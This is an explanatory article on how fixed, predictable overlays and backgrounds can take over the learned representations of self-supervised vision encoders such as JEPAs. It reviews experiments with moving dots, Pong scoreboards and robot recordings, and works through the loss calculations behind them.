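# Shortcut features in self-supervised vision encoders: how faint, predictable overlays can dominate learned representations

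## How image encoders learn without labels, and what a shortcut is

Self-supervised learning trains neural networks on unlabelled data. In computer vision, it usually produces an encoder, a network that turns an image into a short list of numbers called the image's latent, or representation. Other programs then use the latent instead of the pixels for tasks such as sorting photographs into categories or planning a robot's movements. In *VICReg*, Bardes, Ponce and LeCun (2021) trained a standard network on the ImageNet photo collection without labels. A simple classifier using the network's latents then picked the correct category out of 1,000 for 73.2% of test images, compared with 76.5% when the same network is trained with labels.

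Without labels, nothing in the training specifies which contents of an image matter. The encoder learns by making its latents of related images, such as two frames of one video, agree with or predict one another, and it can use any content that makes this easy. Sometimes the easiest content to use is unrelated to what the picture shows, such as a watermark, a timestamp or a weak noise pattern. The latent may then encode that content instead of the objects in the picture.

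In a short example clip, a ball moves across a plain background. The clip also contains a faint noise pattern that is the same in every frame but differs from clip to clip. The ball and background make up the scene, and the noise is an overlay, a pattern on top of the image that isn't part of the scene. A useful encoder would produce latents from which we can read off the ball's position.

An encoder cannot keep everything in an image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers, while the encoder in *VICReg* outputs 2,048. In *Predictive Closure*, Levy, Lidayan and Goldberg (2026) gave their encoders a latent of three numbers so that even very simple image sequences would not fit. They use "feature" for any variable of the image, such as the height of the ball, and count a feature as represented when its value can be recovered from the latent. When an image has more features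 than fit, the encoder must discard some, and the training objective determines which.

### Three families of training

*From Alignment to Prediction* (Dutta, Vyas and Roy, 2026) groups self-supervised methods by whether their objectives use the latents of two versions of an image, the missing pixels of an image, or the latent of a missing part.

Contrastive learning compares the latents of different versions of an image. The encoder receives two altered copies of one photograph, such as two random crops with shifted colours, along with a batch of other photographs. Training treats the two copies as related, and they are called a positive pair. Two frames of one video clip can also form a positive pair. The loss, the number that training reduces, is lower when the latents of the pair are more similar to each other than to the latents of the other images. An encoder that gave every image the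 same latent would have a high loss, because the two copies would be no more similar to each other than to the other images. SimCLR and MoCo are well-known methods of this kind, and they need many other images for the comparison, either in large batches or in a stored queue.

In masked reconstruction, the encoder receives an image with a large share of its patches missing, and a second network, the decoder, predicts the missing pixels from the resulting latent. Training minimises the squared difference between the predicted and true values. The standard example is the masked autoencoder (MAE). A constant latent would also fail here, because the decoder could only produce the same image from it every time. The drawback is that the objective has to account for every pixel difference. *The Annotated JEPA* (Litman, 2026) gives the example of two patches that show the same object but differ in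 hundreds of pixels because of lighting or JPEG compression.

A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, also fills in missing content, but it predicts the content's latent instead of its pixels. *Self-Supervised Learning from Images with a Joint-Embedding Predictive Architecture* (Assran et al., 2023) introduced the version for still images. This version picks four target blocks, each covering 15% to 20% of the image, and a large context block, then removes from the context any parts that overlap with the targets. A predictor network estimates the targets' latents from the context's latents, and training minimises the squared distance between the predicted and actual latents.

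In *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), the encoder turns a video frame into a latent, and the predictor uses this latent and the action of a robot or game character to predict the next frame's latent. The ball clip works the same way, but without the action. The encoder turns frame 5 into a latent, and the predictor uses it to predict the latent of frame 6. The encoder then computes the latent of the real frame 6, and training reduces the squared distance between the predicted and computed latents.

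A JEPA is attractive because its latent can leave out random detail that no predictor could get right. The same freedom also creates a risk. As Levy and colleagues point out, the encoder produces both the input and the target of the prediction, so training determines what to predict at the same time as how to predict it.

The families overlap more than their names suggest. In *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features*, Sobal and colleagues (2022) trained one of their JEPAs with the contrastive loss from SimCLR. The method in *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) has no predictor and instead pulls the latents of several crops of an image towards the average latent of the larger crops.

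### Collapse, and the term that prevents it

Levy and colleagues write the general JEPA objective as a sum of two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(f(X_t)) - f(X_{t+1})\rVert^2 + \lambda\, R(f(X_t))$$

Here $X_t$ is the frame at time $t$, $f$ is the encoder, and $g$ is the predictor. The first term is the squared prediction error, averaged over pairs of consecutive frames. $R$ is the anti-collapse term, a penalty that depends on how the latents of many inputs spread out, and $\lambda$ is its positive weight, which Maes and colleagues set to 0.1.

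Without $R$, a useless solution can minimize the error. If the encoder outputs (0, 0, 0) for every frame of every clip, the predictor only has to output (0, 0, 0) too, and the squared error is exactly zero, the lowest possible value. The latent then holds no information about the ball, the pattern or anything else. This failure is called collapse, and it happens in practice. Balestriero and LeCun report that removing the usual safeguards from image JEPAs leaves encoders that perform at chance level.

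To prevent collapse, VICReg penalises any number in the latent whose standard deviation across a batch of images falls below a threshold, and also penalises pairs of numbers that rise and fall together. SIGReg, which Balestriero and LeCun introduced with LeJEPA, projects the latents onto many random directions and penalises departures from a bell curve along each one, so that the latents should form a round Gaussian cloud. Das and Chaudhari (2026), in *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, show that the cloud is not round in practice and argue that a round one is too strict a target. They disagree with Balestriero and LeCun about the ideal shape of the cloud, but both groups want one that does not shrink to a point.

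Some JEPAs have no explicit $R$. V-JEPA, a version for video, takes its targets from a second encoder whose weights are a moving average of the first's. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) write in *Rethinking JEPA* that this prevents collapse, and they show that a second encoder with frozen weights is enough. It is less clear why the moving average works. Maes and colleagues note that it does not in general minimise any well-defined objective, which is one reason the two-term form is easier to reason about.

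VICReg and SIGReg both constrain how latents spread over a batch, regardless of which property of the images produces the spread. A faint noise pattern can produce it just as well as a ball can.

### Reading a latent with a probe

Researchers use a probe to test what a latent contains, because the training loss does not show this. They freeze the encoder, run it on images about which they already know some fact, and train a small model to predict that fact from the latents. Then they score the small model on images not used to train it. For the ball clip, the fact is the ball's position. A linear probe, the simplest kind, computes the horizontal position as a weighted sum of the numbers in the latent, plus a constant. Sobal and colleagues used a linear probe to check whether their encoders had kept the location of a moving dot. The natural baseline for the score is the error from always guessing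 the middle of the frame.

A good score on fresh images is strong evidence. The information is in the latent and is easy to get out. (It may still take up very little of the latent, since a probe can pick out a signal that makes up a tiny share of the total variation.)

A bad linear probe score is much weaker evidence. Suppose two numbers in the latent have the same sign when the ball is on the left and opposite signs when it is on the right, with all four sign combinations equally common and the sizes of the numbers unrelated to their signs. Any weighted sum of the two is uncorrelated with the ball's side, yet the sign of their product always identifies it. A small nonlinear network could learn this rule, but a linear probe cannot. So a failed linear probe shows only that the latent does not hold the information in a linear form.

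Masked reconstruction shows how misleading a linear score can be. With encoders of the same size, Assran and colleagues report a linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet of 77.2% for MAE and 79.3% for their own JEPA. The gap is far wider on iNaturalist 2018, a collection of species photographs, where MAE scores 32.9% and JEPA 47.6%. But MAE does well when researchers fine-tune it, meaning they train the whole encoder further on labelled images. This shows that the linear score understates what the first round of training achieved, although it doesn't show that the frozen latent already contained the information, because fine-tuning changes the encoder.

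If a linear probe fails, the cleaner follow-up is to train a nonlinear probe on the same frozen latent. If that also fails with plenty of training data, the feature is probably absent from the latent, though this is still an inference from one particular probe. Levy and colleagues say that probe accuracy only approximates whether a latent represents a feature.

### What counts as a shortcut

The term "shortcut" comes from research on networks that learn from labels. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder or different conditions. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons, using images in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with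 the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared in other places, because it had learned location and ignored shape.

One of the medical cases they describe is closer to an overlay. A network for detecting pneumonia on X-rays did surprisingly badly on scans from hospitals outside its training data. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and could then guess the diagnosis fairly well from that hospital's pneumonia rate.

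Nothing in the star and moon images makes shape the right answer rather than location. Geirhos and colleagues say that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", and that a network could not possibly infer it from that training data. Self-supervised training provides even less information about what people intended, because it has no labels. The definition therefore changes slightly for a self-supervised encoder, where a shortcut feature is one that satisfies the training objective but does not serve the tasks people want the encoder for. Whether a feature is a shortcut thus depends on the task. The noise pattern on the ball clip is useless for tracking the ball, but it is ideal for working out which frames came from the same clip.

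It also means the loss on held-out clips doesn't reveal the shortcut. New clips have their own fixed patterns, which the encoder handles just as well, so the loss stays low.

The literature doesn't always distinguish shortcuts from collapse (Balestriero and LeCun call collapse itself a shortcut solution), but the two failures affect the latents differently. In complete collapse, every latent is nearly the same. In dimensional collapse, a milder form, the latents vary only along a few directions. Simple statistics on the latents reveal both forms. With a shortcut feature, the same statistics can look normal because the latents vary along every direction, even though they vary with the shortcut instead of the image content the encoder is meant to capture.

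Sobal and colleagues describe a hypothetical extreme case in which the encoder copies a fixed Gaussian noise background into the latent and the predictor returns its input unchanged. The prediction error is zero because the noise stays the same from frame to frame. The noise differs from clip to clip and its values are independent of one another, so both of VICReg's penalties are also zero as long as the noise varies strongly enough. SIGReg would not prevent this either, since its target distribution is independent Gaussian noise of unit variance. The total loss is minimal, yet the latent contains no information about the moving object.

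That example is constructed, and only experiments can show whether real training produces anything like it. There is some evidence, though, that preventing collapse is not enough. In *Spectral-Target Physical Latent Structuring for JEPA-Style World Models*, Zhu, Penachio and colleagues (2026) studied JEPAs of the LeWorldModel type, in which SIGReg does prevent collapse. They still found a failure, which they call "physical representation laziness", mostly in fast-changing environments.

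### Three kinds of pattern

Whether a pattern can work as a shortcut depends on how it varies from frame to frame and from clip to clip. Suppose one number in the latent measures only the overlay and is scaled to have a variance of 1 if it varies at all.

Some overlays are identical in all clips, like a channel logo that always sits in the same corner. The number that measures the logo never changes, so it is trivial to predict. But its standard deviation across a batch is zero, so VICReg gives it close to the largest penalty a single number can receive. An encoder gains nothing by keeping the logo in contrastive learning either, because the logo does not distinguish one image from another.

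The faint noise on the ball clip is a pattern that stays the same within each clip but differs between clips. A number that encodes this pattern is constant from frame to frame, so the prediction error is zero, and it varies between clips, as the anti-collapse term requires. A running timestamp works almost as well if the clips start at different times of day, because each reading determines the next even though the time keeps changing.

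A resampled pattern is drawn afresh for every frame. It has ample variance, but the current frame carries no information about the next frame's pattern. The predictor can do no better than guess the average, which gives an expected squared error equal to the variance, here 1. Filling the latent with anything even partly predictable, such as the position of a smoothly rolling ball, gives a lower error. Levy and colleagues add the exception that an unpredictable feature can be worth encoding if it helps to predict other features. For example, the colour of a traffic light helps to predict whether a waiting cyclist will ride off, and in their experiments a light of this kind became easier to decode the more it helped. This exception does not apply to pure noise, because it does not help to predict anything.

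The resampled pattern is useful mainly as a control. In a single frame, the fixed and resampled patterns look exactly alike, with the same brightness and the same amount of the ball hidden behind the noise. If an encoder represents the ball under the resampled pattern but not under the fixed one, the difference must come from how the pattern behaves over time rather than from the noise itself.

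## Experiments that add a fixed pattern to moving scenes

### A moving dot on a noisy background

Sobal and colleagues followed up their hypothetical noise-copying encoder with an experiment. They generated 17-frame videos of a blurred dot moving around a square of 28 by 28 pixels, and added noise to the background. Between frames, the dot moves by a random step of at most 14% of the square's width, and the predictor receives this step as the action.

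The noise was either a random brightness for every pixel or a photograph from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles. In some datasets the noise stayed fixed, as in the ball clip, and in others it changed every frame. A coefficient set its strength. At 1, the brightest noise pixel was as bright as the brightest pixel of the dot.

They then trained the same encoder, with a latent of 512 numbers, on different objectives. Two of the models were JEPAs, one using VICReg's penalties to prevent collapse and the other using SimCLR's contrastive loss. A reconstruction model was trained to turn each predicted latent back into the frame's pixels. They also trained the whole network on the dot's true positions to see how low the error could go.

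Sobal and colleagues test how well the dot's position can be recovered throughout a clip. The encoder processes only the first frame. From the resulting latent and the list of steps, the predictor computes a latent for each of the 16 later frames, and a linear probe estimates the dot's position from all of them. A large error can therefore mean that the encoder didn't record where the dot started, or that the predictor didn't update the position correctly. The experiment used a million clips for training, 300,000 for fitting the probe and 10,000 for the final score.

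Every method worked without noise and with noise that changed in each frame. Both JEPAs failed with fixed noise, whether the background was random pixels or a photograph. Reconstruction located the dot well in all conditions up to a noise strength of 1.5, where the noise is brighter than the dot.

When trained by reconstruction, the same encoder could extract the dot's position from the same images, so the noise did not make the dot impossible to find. The results with resampled noise also rule out the explanation that the JEPA objectives simply work poorly on cluttered images. The encoder gets only one frame during the test, so it cannot average the resampled noise away over several frames, and the difference in the results must come from training.

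The dot and the fixed noise were both predictable, so predictability alone doesn't explain why the noise dominated the representation. The dot's next position is its current position plus the step, cut off at the edge of the square, and the predictor receives the step. A latent containing the dot's position could in principle have had no prediction error. The fixed noise was only easier to predict, since the predictor could return it unchanged.

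The comparison shows that the noise's behaviour over time matters, but it doesn't show whether this is because the noise is predictable or because it stays the same. Sobal and colleagues emphasise staying the same and say that JEPAs focus on "slow features". A pattern that changes in every frame by a simple rule, such as a running timestamp, would help to tell the two apart, but their backgrounds did not include one.

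Poor settings are not a good explanation either. For each type and level of noise, the researchers tried 100 random combinations of hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, and ran the best combination with three random seeds. The JEPAs did well with resampled noise. They tolerated more of it without retuning, while reconstruction failed on resampled random pixels until its settings were adjusted.

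### A stationary dot in place of the noise

Sobal and colleagues show the results with noise only as curves, but they give exact numbers for a variant with three dots and no noise. A red dot moves by steps that the predictor receives as input. A green dot moves in the same way, but the predictor doesn't receive its steps. A blue dot stays still within each clip and changes position between clips, so it behaves like a fixed pattern. Each dot has its own colour channel, so none can hide another.

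The errors below are fractions of the square's width, and lower is better.

| Training objective | Red dot (known steps) | Green dot (unknown steps) | Blue dot (stationary) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| JEPA with VICReg | 0.277 | 0.273 | 0.066 |
| JEPA with SimCLR | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0.025 |
| Pixel reconstruction | 0.021 | 0.182 | 0.026 |
| Predicting the action | 0.035 | 0.298 | 0.272 |
| True positions as labels | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
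| No training | 0.235 | 0.278 | 0.265 |
| Always guessing the centre | 0.304 | 0.304 | 0.289 |

The red dot's position is harder to read from the trained VICReg model than from a network with random weights, while training cut the error for the blue dot to a quarter of its starting value. This happened even though the researchers chose the settings with the lowest average error over all three dots, which should have favoured models that kept the moving ones. A simple lack of space is unlikely to explain the result, since the positions of three dots come to six numbers and the latent has 512.

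Sobal and colleagues conclude that both JEPAs captured only the stationary dot, but the SimCLR results are also consistent with a milder conclusion. The green dot's movement is unpredictable, so even the network trained on true positions has an error of 0.180 for it, roughly what one would get by knowing only where the dot started. SimCLR's error is close to that, at 0.193 for both the green dot and the red dot. Its latent may well have contained the starting positions of both moving dots, and the failure may have been in how the predictor used the red dot's steps. A probe on the first frame alone would show whether the latent contained those positions.

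The objective in the fourth row trains the encoder so that a small added layer can predict the action from the latents of two consecutive frames. It did very well with every kind of noise, because a fixed background contains no information about the dot's step. For the same reason, it failed to encode the blue dot, which is stationary. Ignoring a stationary object is harmless if the object is a watermark, but not if it is a wall that a robot has to avoid.

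### How faint the pattern can be

A fixed pattern can still be conspicuous. If the pattern is a photograph as bright as the dot, it would be unsurprising for an encoder to represent it. To test whether faint patterns have the same effect, researchers need to dim the pattern step by step without changing how it behaves over time. If the latent encodes the dot again as soon as the pattern is dimmer than the dot, visual prominence matters a great deal. If the dot is still missing from the latent, something other than prominence must explain why the pattern dominates.

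Sobal and colleagues did vary the strength, and their results suggest that it matters to some extent. When they kept the settings that worked best without noise, the JEPAs failed at lower noise levels than when they retuned the settings for each level. Retuning could not have helped if every fixed pattern, however weak, had been enough to remove the dot. Their measure of strength also understates the noise, because it compares the brightest pixels, while the random noise covers all 784 pixels of the frame and the dot covers only a few.

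The Enigma Team's 2026 post "The obsessed encoder" deals more directly with weak patterns. According to Levy and colleagues, the Enigma Team found that even a small pattern took over most of the latent when it stayed the same within each sequence, but that the encoder ignored the pattern when it was redrawn for every observation. The pattern's texture or sharp edges cannot explain the first result, because the redrawn pattern would then have taken over the latent too.

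Levy and colleagues' summary does not quantify the pattern's strength or its share of the latent. It is good evidence that a pattern need not be prominent to have this effect, but it does not establish how weak the pattern can be before the effect stops.

Even if a fixed pattern takes over most of the latent, a probe might still find the scene in what remains. In the noise experiment, Sobal and colleagues showed that a linear probe could no longer find the dot, but they only hypothesised that the noise had replaced it. The three-dot variant comes closest to testing both whether the pattern takes over and whether the scene is lost, because it probed for the stationary object as well as the moving ones.

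### The scoreboard and the ball in Pong

In *MotionJEPA*, Karmann, Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar failure with a video game's scoreboard, which, unlike the patterns so far, serves a purpose in the picture. They built a simple version of Pong, in which two bats hit a ball back and forth, and trained LeWorldModel on ten million clips of four frames each. The clips start from random scores, and a score changes only when a player misses the ball. Over four frames the scoreboard therefore behaves much like a fixed pattern, though not a faint one.

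The ball moves by fixed rules, and the predictor receives the latents of three frames, which is enough to estimate the ball's speed. Like the dot, the ball is harder to predict than its competitor but far from random.

Karmann and colleagues used a six-layer nonlinear probe so that it could find information in whatever form the latent encoded it. They also sampled the starting positions of the ball and bats independently. Otherwise, a probe might have inferred a bat's position from the ball's, and the latent would have seemed to encode the bat when it didn't. In the table, an error of 1 means the probe did no better than always guessing the average. They count a feature as kept if its error is 0.1 or less.

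| Encoder | Ball | Bats | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No training | 0.143 | 0.093 | 0.115 |
| LeWorldModel, default settings | 0.999 | 1.002 | 0.003 |
| LeWorldModel, tuned | 0.163 | 0.018 | 0.012 |
| Predicting the action | 1.001 | 0.002 | 1.002 |
| MotionJEPA | 0.005 | 0.003 | 0.004 |

With its default settings, LeWorldModel kept the score almost perfectly and lost the ball completely. It lost the bats too. (Karmann and colleagues also describe this type of training as keeping the bats, which fits the tuned version and not the default one.)

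The most informative control in the table is the untrained network. Random weights scramble an image without erasing it, so a good nonlinear probe could still find the ball fairly well. After training, the probe could not find the ball at all. Training must have removed the information, because the untrained result shows that the ball was large enough for the encoder to register and the probe was strong enough to read it.

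In another game, a dinosaur jumps over cacti while clouds drift past, and probes run during training show the encoder learning the dinosaur's height and then losing it. The probe error for height fell to about 0.1 after 5,000 training steps, then climbed back to 1.0 by step 20,000 and stayed there. The training loss did not reveal this, so someone who ran a probe early and then watched only the loss would have wrongly concluded that the encoder still represented the height.

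Tuning the weight of SIGReg, the anti-collapse term, weakens the Pong result, though. Karmann and colleagues tried ten weights, and the best for Pong was 100, compared with a default of 0.09. It reduced the error in the ball's position to 0.163, which is a large improvement over losing the ball but no better than the untrained network. The error rose to 0.471 when the probe had to read the position from latents predicted up to five frames ahead. SIGReg normally measures how latents spread across clips at one point in time. When the researchers instead pooled the frames from all points in time and tuned the weight again, the error in Pong fell to 0.012.

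Karmann and colleagues call the failure a fundamental limitation rather than a matter of settings. The Pong results alone don't support that very well, but the results from their other games do. In the dinosaur game, tuning LeWorldModel reduced the average error only from 0.394 to 0.282, and the cactus was still missing. In a golf game with moving obstacles, the average error barely changed, from 0.763 to 0.760. Pooling the frames helped in the golf game, but the average error was still about 0.3 in both games.

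The Pong experiment also lacks the control that makes the dot experiment clear. The score and the ball differ in size, shape, position and speed, and any of these might affect which one the encoder keeps. A version of Pong with a random score in every frame would isolate the effect of the score's stability. Karmann and colleagues' main experiments do not include such a version, and instead compare training methods on the same games.

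The golf game comes closer to a deliberately added pattern, because its wood-grain background varies from clip to clip. After training, LeWorldModel encoded the wood grain with an error of 0.084 and the ball with an error of 0.942. The ball's error was already 0.989 in the untrained network, so training had little information about the ball to remove. A rotating cross on the course is a better example of information lost during training, because its error rose from 0.296 to 1.001.

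### Training on the difference between frames

Karmann and colleagues' remedy is based on the fact that subtracting one frame from the next removes a fixed pattern. Subtracting frame 5 of the ball clip from frame 6 cancels the noise and leaves a bright spot where the ball has arrived and a dark spot where it was before.

MotionJEPA adds two networks to the usual encoder $f$ and predictor. A second encoder, $D$, turns the difference image into a latent of its own. A small network, $P$, tries to predict that latent from the ordinary latents of the two frames:

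$$d_t = D(X_{t+1} - X_t), \qquad \hat d_t = P\big(f(X_t),\, f(X_{t+1})\big)$$

If $f$ has discarded the ball, $P$ has no way of working out where the bright and dark spots are, and its error stays high. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{MSE}(z_{t+1}, \hat z_{t+1}) + 0.25\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(z) + 2\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(d) + 0.5\,\mathrm{MSE}(d_t, \hat d_t)$$

where $z_t = f(X_t)$, $\hat z_{t+1}$ is the predictor's estimate of the next frame's latent, and MSE is the mean squared error. The first two terms are those of LeWorldModel with a different weight. The term $\mathrm{SIGReg}(d)$ keeps $D$ from collapsing, which would let $P$ be right every time without any information about the ball. Both extra networks are needed only during training.

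With the same weights in all three games, MotionJEPA kept every feature that the researchers probed. In Pong, the errors for the ball, the bats and the score were all 0.005 or less. The average error was 0.021 in the dinosaur game and 0.061 in the golf game. However, the information isn't always easy to extract, and a linear probe on the golf game had an average error of 0.407. Predicting ahead also remained harder than describing the current frame, with the ball's error in Pong rising to 0.122 on predicted latents.

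Probe results matter only if the missing information would have been useful, so Karmann and colleagues also measured how well the models could plan. They used four simulated tasks: pushing a T-shaped block, moving a cube with a robot arm, reaching for a target with a two-jointed arm and walking between two rooms. They replaced the plain backgrounds with a wood texture, cropped differently for each run but fixed within it. The planner generated 300 candidate action sequences at a time and used the model's predictions to choose among them.

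Over 25 steps, LeWorldModel succeeded in 20.4% of runs on average and MotionJEPA in 81.8%. The difference was largest in the block-pushing task, where LeWorldModel succeeded in 4.0% of runs and MotionJEPA in 78.4%. Over 50 steps, the averages were 11.8% and 70.3%. A probe for the agent's position in the block-pushing task had an average error of 121.17 for LeWorldModel and 8.60 for MotionJEPA, in the simulator's units of distance.

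Much of this gain is available without difference images if the training data include actions. A model trained to predict the action from two frames reached 77.2% over 25 steps, and combining the two methods gave 86.4%. As the Pong table shows, however, action prediction preserved information only about the bats, which the player controls. This limitation hardly matters in the block-pushing task, where the planner controls the agent and the block moves only when the agent pushes it, but it would matter a great deal for a robot among other moving robots.

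The planning results show that MotionJEPA handles a fixed background better than LeWorldModel does. They are weaker evidence about why LeWorldModel did so badly, because the comparison only used a wood texture that stayed the same in every frame. Some of the failures might come from the texture being busy rather than fixed, and a test with wood that changed in every frame would show how many. The comparison also didn't include a faint version of the texture.

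Subtraction removes only what is exactly constant, so the changing digits of a running timestamp would remain, as would resampled noise. Resampled noise might even cause more trouble for MotionJEPA than for an ordinary JEPA. The network $P$ receives the latents of both frames, so if the encoder copied each frame's noise into its latent, $P$ could use the copies to predict the difference. The ordinary prediction error works against this copying, because the next frame's noise is unpredictable. It would take an experiment to tell which effect is stronger.

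### From small scenes to real video

All of these scenes are much smaller than real video. The dot experiment used a three-layer convolutional encoder on very small images, and the game experiments used a very small vision transformer on images of 112 by 112 pixels. Sobal and colleagues write that it is unclear whether the same will hold for more complicated videos and bigger models, but they suspect it will. They give the example of a JEPA trained on dashcam footage, which might encode the easily predictable clouds and capture little about the traffic.

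Small scenes let researchers change a single property and leave everything else alone, which Levy and colleagues point out is not possible with natural data. The dot experiment could establish a cause because the fixed and resampled backgrounds were otherwise alike. Karmann and colleagues mention later work that reproduced the finding with noise of different timescales and with other predictive architectures.

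The size of the effect is much less likely to carry over to real video. In the dot videos, only the background and the dot's shape stay the same from frame to frame, and the shape is identical in every clip, so it can't help tell clips apart. In a real clip, furniture stays in place, people wear the same clothes, and the light changes slowly, so a watermark is only one of many lasting features an encoder could use. The artificial noise was also different in each of a million clips, whereas a real collection may contain only a handful of watermarks, which gives an encoder far less variation to use.

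A preference for lasting features may suit some tasks. An encoder that represents the furniture and ignores the hands is quite good for recognising kitchens, but poor for teaching a robot to cook, which is the sort of use researchers have in mind when they develop world models like LeWorldModel. In every experiment here, the moving parts of a scene are the most at risk of being ignored, whether the competing feature is noise, a stationary dot, a scoreboard or a wooden table.

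## Why a predictable pattern lowers the training loss however faint it is

A JEPA's loss has two terms, the prediction error and the anti-collapse term, and both depend only on latents. A short calculation with one latent dimension shows how the loss can be lower when that dimension encodes a fixed pattern than when it encodes a moving ball, and why dimming the pattern often makes little difference.

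### The cost of one number in the latent

Let $z_t$ be one number in the latent at frame $t$, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 across clips. The anti-collapse term keeps the variance near a set value, so it is fair to compare features at equal variance. Let $r$ be the correlation between the number's values in consecutive frames. The best linear prediction of the next value is $r z_t$, and its expected squared error is

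$$\mathbb{E}\,(z_{t+1} - r z_t)^2 = 1 - 2r^2 + r^2 = 1 - r^2.$$

If the number encodes the ball's position and $r$ is 0.95, the error is $1 - r^2 = 0.0975$. If it encodes a fixed pattern, $r$ is 1 and the error is 0. If it encodes a resampled pattern, $r$ is 0 and the error is 1. Encoding the fixed pattern instead of the ball's position lowers the loss by 0.0975. The formula doesn't include the ball's size, brightness or importance for later tasks.

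A better predictor reduces the ball's contribution to the loss. With several past frames it can estimate the ball's speed, and with a nonlinear rule it can predict a bounce. Whatever form the predictor takes, the ball's contribution is the share of the variance that the predictor cannot account for.

A running timestamp also adds nothing to the loss, because the predictor only has to add a constant. In this version of the objective, any predictable feature keeps the loss low, not only a slowly changing one.

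Slowness matters more for methods without a predictor, such as LeJEPA, which pull the latents of a positive pair directly together. The loss for one number is $\mathbb{E}(z_{t+1} - z_t)^2 = 2(1-r)$, which is 0.10 for the ball and still 0 for the fixed pattern. A timestamp that advances by $c$ per frame now has a loss of $c^2$.

Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, prove that this objective can recover every variable of a simple world, up to a rotation. The variables in that world are independent and Gaussian, the latent has one dimension per variable, and every variable has the same correlation between frames. The last condition removes the problem, because encoding one variable then lowers the loss no more than encoding another.

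Another test used recordings of a simulated arm with two joints. Between consecutive frames, the correlations were 1.000 for one joint angle and 0.999 for the other. A linear probe could read the slower joint fairly well, with an $R^2$ of 0.71 (1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than guessing the average). For the faster joint, $R^2$ was −0.03. This tiny difference in correlation seems to have been enough to make one joint unreadable, but the pattern did not hold at longer intervals. With frames eight steps apart, the probe read both joints about equally well, and with frames sixteen steps apart it read the faster one better. The recordings also break several other assumptions of the proof, so they illustrate the preference but do not test it cleanly.

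### An encoder that copies the noise

The noise-copying encoder that Sobal and colleagues describe in *Joint Embedding Predictive Architectures Focus on Slow Features* extends the calculation from one number to the whole latent. Its latent is a copy of the fixed noise, so its prediction error is zero. VICReg's variance term adds up

$$\max\!\left(0,\ \gamma - \sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(z_j) + \epsilon}\right)$$

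over the numbers $z_j$ of the latent, where $\gamma$ is the required standard deviation and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. This is zero as long as the noise has a standard deviation of at least $\gamma$. With random-pixel noise, the 784 pixels of a frame in the dot videos offer enough independent values to fill all 512 numbers of the latent.

The argument for SimCLR uses a theorem by Wang and Isola. As the number of other images grows without limit, the contrastive loss reaches its minimum if the latents of each positive pair are identical and the latents as a whole are spread evenly over a sphere. Latents made of independent Gaussian values with equal variance are spread evenly over the sphere once each is scaled to length 1, so the noise-copying encoder minimizes this loss too.

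### Reaching zero loss and being the best solution

In *H-JEPA*, a paper on robot planning with several stacked JEPAs, Zhang, Terver and colleagues (2026) object that this argument shows only that an encoder can copy the noise and reach zero loss. It doesn't show that the objective favors this encoder over one that tracks the ball, which might also reach zero loss. They add that the argument covers only Gaussian noise and assumes a predictor that returns its input.

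Their own result removes these restrictions. They divide a video into three parts. The background is constant within an episode (here, a clip), differs between episodes, and can be determined exactly from any single frame. The foreground depends on its previous state, the agent's action and some random input. Distractors, such as shadows or other people, move at random and independently of the action. Under this definition, a fixed pattern is part of the background, as are the furniture and the lighting.

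The first part of the proof concerns the anti-collapse term. Suppose this term depends only on how individual latents are distributed over the whole dataset, and is zero for some target distribution. Suppose also that the background varies continuously, so that no single background has positive probability. Then an encoder that uses only the background can match the target distribution exactly with no prediction error. Zhang and colleagues construct such an encoder by turning the background into a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1, and then turning that number into a draw from the target distribution.

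This works for any target distribution, so changing the target's shape would not help. Balestriero and LeCun criticise older anti-collapse terms as under-specified, because a degenerate latent can satisfy them. SIGReg specifies the shape of the latents much more precisely, but the proof shows that it does not determine which image content produces that shape.

The second part compares what different encoders cost. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be the lowest prediction error that any predictor can reach with a given encoder. Zhang and colleagues prove that

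$$\mathcal{E} \ge \nu \ge 0,$$

where $\nu$ is the variance of the next latent that would remain even for someone who knew the complete current state of the world and the action. An encoder that reads only the background has $\nu = 0$ and also $\mathcal{E} = 0$. An encoder whose latent registers any random part of the ball's movement has $\nu > 0$, and no predictor can remove that error. If the unpredictable 9.75% of the ball's variance is truly random, for example, then $\nu$ is 0.0975.

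When a scene's movement is partly random, an encoder that represents the background therefore has a lower loss than one whose latent captures that randomness. Increasing the weight of the anti-collapse term doesn't change this, because that term is already zero for the background encoder.

The theorem, however, allows encoders of any form, including functions too irregular for a real network to learn. It identifies the minimum but does not show that training will reach it. Zhang and colleagues therefore also trained a JEPA with SIGReg on DROID, a collection of real robot recordings in which the room, lighting and objects change between episodes. They tried five SIGReg weights, with three random seeds for each.

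In all fifteen runs, the predictor almost entirely stopped using the robot's actions. Swapping in the actions from another episode changed its predictions by less than 5%. In every run that lasted beyond epoch 50, only 0.8% to 1.6% of the latent's variance was within episodes, and the rest was between episodes. Increasing SIGReg's weight sixteen-fold only delayed the point at which the predictor stopped using the actions, from epoch 13 to epoch 57.

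These runs pooled frames from different times in SIGReg, as Karmann and colleagues did with some success in Pong. Pooling penalises a latent that stays constant throughout an episode, because the episode's $T$ frames then contribute $T$ identical latents to a test that assumes independent draws. Zhang and colleagues calculate the extra penalty as $\lambda(T-1)\kappa$, where $\lambda$ is SIGReg's weight and $\kappa$ is the test's average value on Gaussian data. On DROID, this penalty was too small to prevent the failure.

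The DROID runs involve whole backgrounds, so they are evidence about constant content in general, not faint overlays. The theory also has an exception when the background is the same in every episode. Like the channel logo, such a background supplies no variance, so SIGReg alone rules out an encoder that represents only the background. This is why Zhang and colleagues could train on simulations with a fixed camera and background without the extra action-prediction term they needed for DROID.

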